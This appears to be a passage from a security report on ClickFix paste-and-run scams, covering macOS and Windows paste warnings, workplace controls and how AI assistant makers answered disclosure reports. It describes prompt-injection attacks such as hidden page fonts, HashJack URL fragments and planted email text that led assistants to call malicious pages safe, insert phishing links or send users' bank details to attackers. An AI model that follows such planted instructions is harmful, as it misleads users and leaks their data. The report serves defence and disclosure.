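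In macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, Apple added a warning for people who paste text into Terminal, shown only to those who rarely use a terminal. According to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026), the alert is headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and tells users that scammers often encourage people to paste text into Terminal. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* says the warning appears regardless of what the text contains, although the heading suggests that the Mac has found something wrong with the command. *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, acodega's analysis of how the feature works, reports that even "hello world" triggers the warning.

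The warning depends on who is pasting and where the text came from. Apple's guide gives the first four of these conditions, and acodega adds the fifth:

| The warning appears only if | So it misses |
|---|---|
| The user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days | Someone who used it last week, perhaps to follow another online guide |
| The Mac has no common developer tools | Most programmers |
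| The text came from a listed app, such as a browser, Mail or Messages | Text copied from any other app |
| The owner set up the Mac more than 24 hours ago | Someone installing software on a new Mac |
| The user has never clicked "Paste Anyway" | Anyone who has overridden the warning before |

Under the first condition, opening Terminal restarts the 30-day period, so someone who heeds the warning one day and is talked into trying again the next would presumably not see it the second time. Under the fifth condition, someone who overrides the warning once to install a legitimate program no longer gets it for later scams.

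For everyone else, the warning appears at a useful moment, just before the user runs something from a web page for the first time in at least a month. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* lists chat agents among the possible sources of the text, so the warning may also help when an assistant has repeated a command from hidden text. A Tom's Guide reporter who tried the warning thought it worked well and wanted the same on Windows (*I put Apple’s new macOS ClickFix warnings to the test*). But nobody seems to have measured how many people click "Paste Anyway".

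Attackers soon avoided Terminal altogether. *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026), published on 8 April 2026, about two weeks after macOS 26.4 came out, described a fake Apple page about freeing up disk space. The page's "Execute" button opened Script Editor, an Apple program for writing and running scripts, with the attackers' script already filled in. The visitor had to let the browser open the program and then run the script. They didn't have to copy or paste anything, so the attack wouldn't have triggered a clipboard check or the Terminal warning. The newest version of macOS did warn that the script came from an unidentified developer.

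The paste warning in Windows Terminal appears only if the text contains a line break, so a long command on one line doesn't trigger it. According to the post on text/plain, the warning helps only if the user suspects they might be under attack. The Run box doesn't seem to have a comparable warning. In May 2026, Microsoft's *The new Run dialog* announced a rebuilt version with a modern design and faster opening, at first as an option for people who test early releases of Windows. Microsoft also found that some people paste text into the Run box only to strip its formatting, then copy it out again. Showing a warning when someone presses Enter, rather than on every paste, would avoid annoying them.

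### Limits in managed workplaces

An employer can also remove places where staff could run a command. Microsoft recommends disabling the Run box for people who don't need it, or using a rule that stops it from launching built-in Windows programs such as PowerShell. Most office workers would probably not notice either change.

However, the Run box is only one of many places that accept commands. File Explorer's address bar and the dialog for opening or saving a file also accept them, and the post on text/plain reports that a real campaign used the file dialog. Task Manager can also start programs. Blocking only the Run box would not stop TerminalFix, which sends people to Terminal or PowerShell.

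Blocking PowerShell still leaves attackers other built-in tools. Microsoft (2026) described CrashFix, a variant that crashes the victim's browser and then offers to repair it. The command it supplies uses "finger", an old Windows tool for looking up users on other computers, which few administrators would think to block. A list of approved programs is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks tools the administrator has never heard of. However, someone has to maintain the list and deal with complaints when it blocks legitimate work.

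Microsoft also suggests allowing PowerShell to run only signed scripts. This rule applies mainly to script files, so it may not stop a command that someone pastes directly into the PowerShell window. Programmers and support staff also need tools like PowerShell for their jobs, and ClickFix pages that imitate software guides target them.

### After the command starts

Once the command is running, security software can assess it by its behaviour. Disguising the text then helps an attacker less, because the command still has to contact a server or start another program. Windows also lets antivirus software inspect scripts as PowerShell runs them.

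These checks let many ClickFix commands through in early 2025. Microsoft's researchers responded by automatically collecting disguised commands from the Run box's history in Windows, extracting the web addresses in them, and blocking any new malicious addresses. If the first command can't reach its server, it can't download the malware. But commands pasted into Terminal don't go into that history, so this method collects less data from TerminalFix attacks.

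A second Mac protection, Apple's built-in malware tool XProtect, examines what a command does. After someone pastes text into any terminal program, XProtect follows the programs that the command starts, and blocks connections to known malicious addresses and behaviour that matches known malware. Unlike the paste warning, it doesn't depend on how often the person uses Terminal. Wardle (2026), in *No Paste for You!*, found that macOS gives XProtect information about which app the text came from and which app is receiving it. Other companies' security tools can't get this information, so Wardle's own free tool, BlockBlock, has to watch for the keyboard shortcut for pasting, which Wardle considers less than ideal.

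The route the command takes determines which of these defences can act:

| What the page asks the visitor to do | Clipboard check | Warning in the receiving program | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste into the Windows Run box | Yes | None apparent | Yes |
| Paste into Windows Terminal | Yes | If the text contains a line break | Yes |
| Paste into Terminal on a Mac | Yes | For infrequent users | Yes |
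| Type a command into Terminal on a Mac | No | No | Not the check that follows a paste |
| Run a ready-made script in Script Editor | No | On recent versions of macOS | A scan for known malicious scripts |

Monitoring covers the most routes but leaves the least time to respond. An infostealer only needs to copy some files and send them out, so monitoring software that detects it a minute late may remove it after the passwords have been stolen.

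### Giving the assistant the exact command

Malwarebytes advises pasting the exact command into an AI assistant. This is better than asking about the page because the assistant doesn't have to find the command or judge it alongside a reputable address or a decoy story. If the chat doesn't include the page, the page's hidden instructions can't reach the assistant either. A browser side panel may add the open tab automatically, so starting a new chat elsewhere is safer.

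The command can still contain misleading words, such as the phrase "Microsoft Defender Services Secure Access" in one that Microsoft found. The attackers probably meant the phrase for the victim, but an assistant would read it too. A leading model should be able to distinguish such a phrase from what the command does.

A page can display one command and copy another, as Pogorelec notes, so the user should paste the clipboard's contents into the chat rather than retype what the page displays. The user should not inspect the clipboard by pasting it into the terminal, because a line break in the pasted text can make the command run immediately.

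If the user clicks the page's "copy" button again after the check, the page can put a different command on the clipboard. Someone who decides to run the command should copy it from their own message in the chat, since that is the version the assistant read.

A short command is harder to assess when it only fetches other code, as in the fake Atlas guide. In the Script Editor attack, an assistant that decoded the command would have found a web address but not the AMOS infostealer, which came only with the second download.

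Users have good reason to stop when the assistant warns them about a command, but they can rely much less on its approval. If the command downloads and runs a program, the user has to trust whoever controls the server, and can learn little from the command's text about whether that trust is justified.

### A worked decision

Suppose someone wants to know when the local swimming pool opens. The pool's website appears for a moment, and then what looks like a Cloudflare check covers it. They tick the box, and the page asks them to press the Windows key and R, paste, and press Enter. The web address is correct, and their browsing assistant, which has read the timetable underneath, tells them the page is safe when they ask.

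Someone who visits a pool's website for its timetable and sees a CAPTCHA telling them to run a terminal command should close the tab. A genuine CAPTCHA never needs a terminal command. It works inside the web page, for example by asking the visitor to tick a box or pick out some pictures. The visitor doesn't need to ask the assistant about the command, because a real CAPTCHA wouldn't include even a harmless one. The command may still be on the clipboard, but it does nothing there, and copying any other text will normally replace it. The visitor can phone the pool for its opening hours and mention that someone may have broken into its website.

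The same decision applies if the page claims to be fixing a fault. The University of California, Riverside's *Beware of ClickFix Cybersecurity Attacks* (2026) lists requests to open PowerShell or Terminal, or to install an update to continue, among its red flags. According to the University of Florida's *ClickFix Attacks*, some pages fill the whole screen with a fake Windows update, so the user may not realise that the instructions come from a website. Real Windows updates are available in the computer's settings.

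The decision is harder if the user came looking for software, because honest developers also publish installation guides with one-line commands. Suppose a photographer finds such a guide while searching for a program that converts images. They should first go to the developer's own website, without following an advert or a shared AI conversation, and look for an ordinary installer. If the developer offers only a command, the photographer can copy it from that site and paste it into a new chat with an AI assistant. They should stop if the pasted text differs from what the site displays, or if the assistant warns against the command or can't explain part of it. If the assistant says that the command downloads and runs a program, the photographer should run it only if they trust the developer and recognise the download address. Otherwise, they should look for another converter.

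## Whether assistant makers should treat this as a security flaw

Only an assistant's maker can change how it reads a page or how confidently it answers. In mid-December 2025, LayerX reported its font trick to the companies whose assistants had called the page safe. Several of them judged the report by the rules of their bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws.

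### What the makers told LayerX

LayerX published replies from seven makers:

| Maker | Decision | Closed after |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted the report and, according to LayerX, fully addressed the problem | No date given |
| Google | Rated it high priority, then closed it as "overly reliant on social engineering" | 42 days |
| Perplexity | Called it a known limitation of language models | 3 days |
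| Dia's maker | Excluded misleading answers unless the assistant itself leaks data or acts without permission | 2 days |
| OpenAI | Said it lacked the required impact and was out of scope | 1 day |
| xAI | Said model issues were out of scope and belonged at a separate email address | 1 day |
| Anthropic | Excluded social engineering and problems with model responses | Same day |

LayerX is the only source for these replies. It says it contacted every affected maker, but lists no reply from the makers of Fellou, Genspark, Leo or Sigma. LayerX speculates that Google closed the report because a fix would take too much effort, but Google's stated reason was that it couldn't find a scenario in which users came to significant harm. LayerX doesn't describe what Microsoft changed, so the fix could be anything from inspecting fonts to giving a more cautious answer.

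Anthropic's reply was consistent with its published disclosure policy at the time, which excluded both social engineering and "content issues with model prompts and responses".

Microsoft's reply is more surprising, because the company fixed a problem that probably didn't qualify for a bounty, if its 2024 rules still applied in December 2025. Under those rules, Microsoft paid only for Copilot flaws with one of the top two ratings in its severity table for AI flaws. In a 2024 version of that table, Microsoft gave those ratings to attacks that steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf. If an attacker could only influence what the model said, Microsoft called this a "content-related issue" and gave it no security rating.

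### What they did about HashJack

Makers had faced a similar decision a few months earlier over HashJack, which hides instructions for the assistant after the "#" in a web address. Simonovich gives a timeline for each company.

Microsoft confirmed the problem in September 2025 and reported a fix on 27 October. It said it had also dealt with similar variants.

Perplexity took longer. Simonovich couldn't reach the company at first and went through Bugcrowd, which manages bounty programmes for other firms. Bugcrowd closed the case as "Not Applicable" because it saw no security impact, then reopened it after Simonovich sent more scenarios. In October, Perplexity admitted it had mishandled the report, and the case received a critical rating. The final fix arrived on 18 November.

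A Chromium engineer at Google reproduced the behaviour within two days, but the Chrome bounty programme didn't consider it a vulnerability. Google directed Simonovich to its programme for abuse risks, which closed the new report two days later as intended behaviour. The issue was still unresolved when Simonovich published in late November, and Google didn't respond when Hurley asked for comment for *‘HashJack’ demo hides malicious instructions in URL*.

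Perplexity fixed HashJack but rejected LayerX's report a month later. It may have been treating data theft as a security flaw but not bad advice, which would make the two decisions consistent. In Simonovich's tests, Perplexity's Comet browser could send a user's bank details to the attacker by itself, while Copilot and Gemini only showed the user misleading text and links.

Microsoft can't have been applying that rule, because HashJack never got Copilot to send data anywhere. The difficulty of the repair doesn't explain the companies' responses well either. A browser can stop HashJack by not passing the end of the address to the model, which is much easier than checking a page's fonts. But Microsoft reportedly fixed both problems, and Google had fixed neither by the time the two researchers published.

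### The case for leaving it out

In its reply to LayerX, Perplexity made the fullest case against treating this as a security flaw. It said that nobody had run code on its servers, accessed users' data without permission or bypassed a login. The user had to run the command by hand, which Perplexity compared to choosing to follow bad advice from any website.

The assistant also gives the attacker no new power over the computer. The page shows the same command to visitors who have no assistant, and ClickFix spread widely before most people had one. Even if every maker fixed its assistant, the page would work just as well on people who didn't ask an assistant about it.

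Bounty programmes also need limits on what they accept. A chatbot can be wrong about anything, so a programme that paid for wrong answers would never run out of reports, and its staff would have less time for flaws that expose people's private conversations. An engineer can remove an ordinary bug by changing some code, but OpenAI wrote on its bounty page, as quoted by TechTarget in 2023, that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Severity is hard to judge as well. Intigriti, a bounty platform, argues that misleading AI answers don't fit CVSS, the usual scale for rating flaws, because the scale measures technical damage.

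Other companies draw the line in much the same place. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. More than a third had no public way to report a flaw at all, and only 18% mentioned AI problems. Among the policies that did, the researchers counted how often each type of problem was in or out of scope:

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
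|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

A false reassurance most closely resembles harmful output or hallucination. The vendors' most common reasons for excluding a problem were too little demonstrable impact (eight vendors) and expected model behavior (seven). LayerX was given versions of both reasons.

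### The case against

Perplexity's comparison of the assistant to another website with bad advice leaves out why the user opened the assistant. In LayerX's scenario, the user already doubts the website and wants a second opinion. The assistant isn't to blame for being unable to inspect something, but it should tell the user what it couldn't check when it calls the page safe.

Calling the problem a known limitation doesn't help Perplexity's case much either. The limitation is a fair excuse for missing the command, but a maker that knows its assistant may not receive everything on a page has even more reason to stop it from saying the whole page is safe.

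It also matters who causes the wrong answer. Google's (2023) criteria for AI reports excluded false or misleading content that people generate in their own sessions. On LayerX's page, an attacker causes the false answer in someone else's session, and can probably do so again with the next visitor. The same criteria accepted attacks that reliably make a "security control" misclassify something. When someone asks whether a command is safe and the assistant says yes, the assistant is doing a virus scanner's job, even though its maker could truthfully reply that it offers a general assistant and not a virus scanner. The user has no way of knowing that the assistant does this job much less thoroughly.

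Security teams don't normally dismiss a flaw just because the victim has to do something. Microsoft rates an attack one level lower in its severity table if it needs a click. In June 2026, Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reported an attack that stole a Copilot user's emails and files after a single click. Microsoft cited the click in scoring the flaw as medium, but still fixed it. LayerX's trick deserves a lower score because opening a terminal and typing two lines takes much more effort than one click.

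The weakest part of the case for treating this as a security flaw is the claim that people act differently because the advice comes from the assistant. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, describes how hidden text in emails made Microsoft's Copilot add fake security alerts to its summaries. Permiso argues that people have learned to distrust emails but not Copilot's summary panel. That sounds right, but Permiso didn't test it on users, and nobody seems to have tested it for terminal commands either. The effect could still be large for the few people who ask the assistant, since they are the most likely to have closed the page otherwise.

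### Does it earn a bounty?

A company can reasonably exclude wrong answers from its security bounty, but the worry about endless reports is weaker than it looks. Under its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic pays only once for several flaws that share a cause, and a similar rule would stop researchers from collecting a reward for every wrong answer. LayerX's report described one cause and suggested specific remedies, so it was much closer to an ordinary bug report than to a complaint about a chatbot's mistake.

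One programme might now cover such a report. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers planted text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they open "direct paths to user harm" and have a clear remedy. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

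LayerX's report included remedies, so OpenAI would mainly have to decide whether a path counts as "direct" if the user has to type the command. No public decision seems to settle this.

A later report to OpenAI about a related problem doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI couldn't reproduce the first submission and might treat a reproducible one differently. On 29 April, Permiso told OpenAI that a web page could get ChatGPT to put phishing links in its summaries. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* says that OpenAI marked the first submission "Not Reproducible", and Permiso then sent a revised one. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* found no sign of a fix at the time.

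Google has reorganised its bounty programmes, but they don't clearly cover these reports. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the company created a separate bounty programme for AI flaws in 2025 and added rewards for problems in Chrome's AI features. But SecurityWeek reports that the AI programme directs problems with a model's content to the feedback tools inside each product. The programme pays for some phishing attacks, such as those that plant lasting code on a Google-branded site where other users will see it without a warning. A false answer from Gemini also carries Google's name, but LayerX's page plants nothing on Google's sites, so the attack wouldn't qualify.

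Anthropic's May 2026 security policy still excludes social engineering and model responses, and gives an email address for safety problems. Anthropic runs a separate model safety programme to find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get a model to break its rules whatever the question. An assistant's false "safe" answer doesn't qualify as one. The security policy does offer a discretionary $100 for reports that lead Anthropic to describe a security risk in its documentation, so a researcher might be paid for getting the company to warn users about the problem.

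### Should the maker fix it?

A problem can fall outside a bounty and still need fixing. Google classified HashJack as an abuse risk. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explains that such risks are often part of how a feature works, so removing the feature may be wrong, but the feature still needs protections against misuse.

Makers should fix this flaw, at least by stopping the assistant from calling a page safe when it hasn't seen the whole page. Having the assistant compare the page's source with what appears on screen would take more work. With no confirmed victim so far, a maker could reasonably first fix flaws that let attackers steal data without the user's help.

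Microsoft's handling of the Copilot email problem shows that a maker can move quickly. Permiso reported it on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it by 11 March. Microsoft also gave the flaw a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. But Permiso had also got Copilot to put recent Teams messages into a link that would send them to an attacker, and the catalogue entry in GCVE (2026) describes the flaw as information disclosure. The fake alerts alone might not have received a CVE number, so the case doesn't prove that Microsoft counts misleading advice as a vulnerability.

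A company may have acted on a problem even if it closed the bounty report. Anthropic and xAI both have separate addresses for reporting model problems, and LayerX doesn't say whether it wrote to those addresses. The makers could also have changed their assistants without announcing it.

### Who is liable?

Bug bounty rules don't determine whether a maker owes anything to a user who loses money. The attacker is responsible for the theft but may be anonymous and in another country, so a victim might seek compensation from the assistant's maker instead.

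The law differs between countries, but a victim's claim against the maker would probably depend on what the maker had said about the assistant's limits, whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer, and whether the victim would have run the command anyway. The last point could be very hard to prove, because the page alone might have been persuasive enough.

LayerX's report could matter in such a case, even though most makers rejected it, because a company that was told about a problem in detail will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. No court seems to have ruled on an assistant's false assurance about a terminal command.
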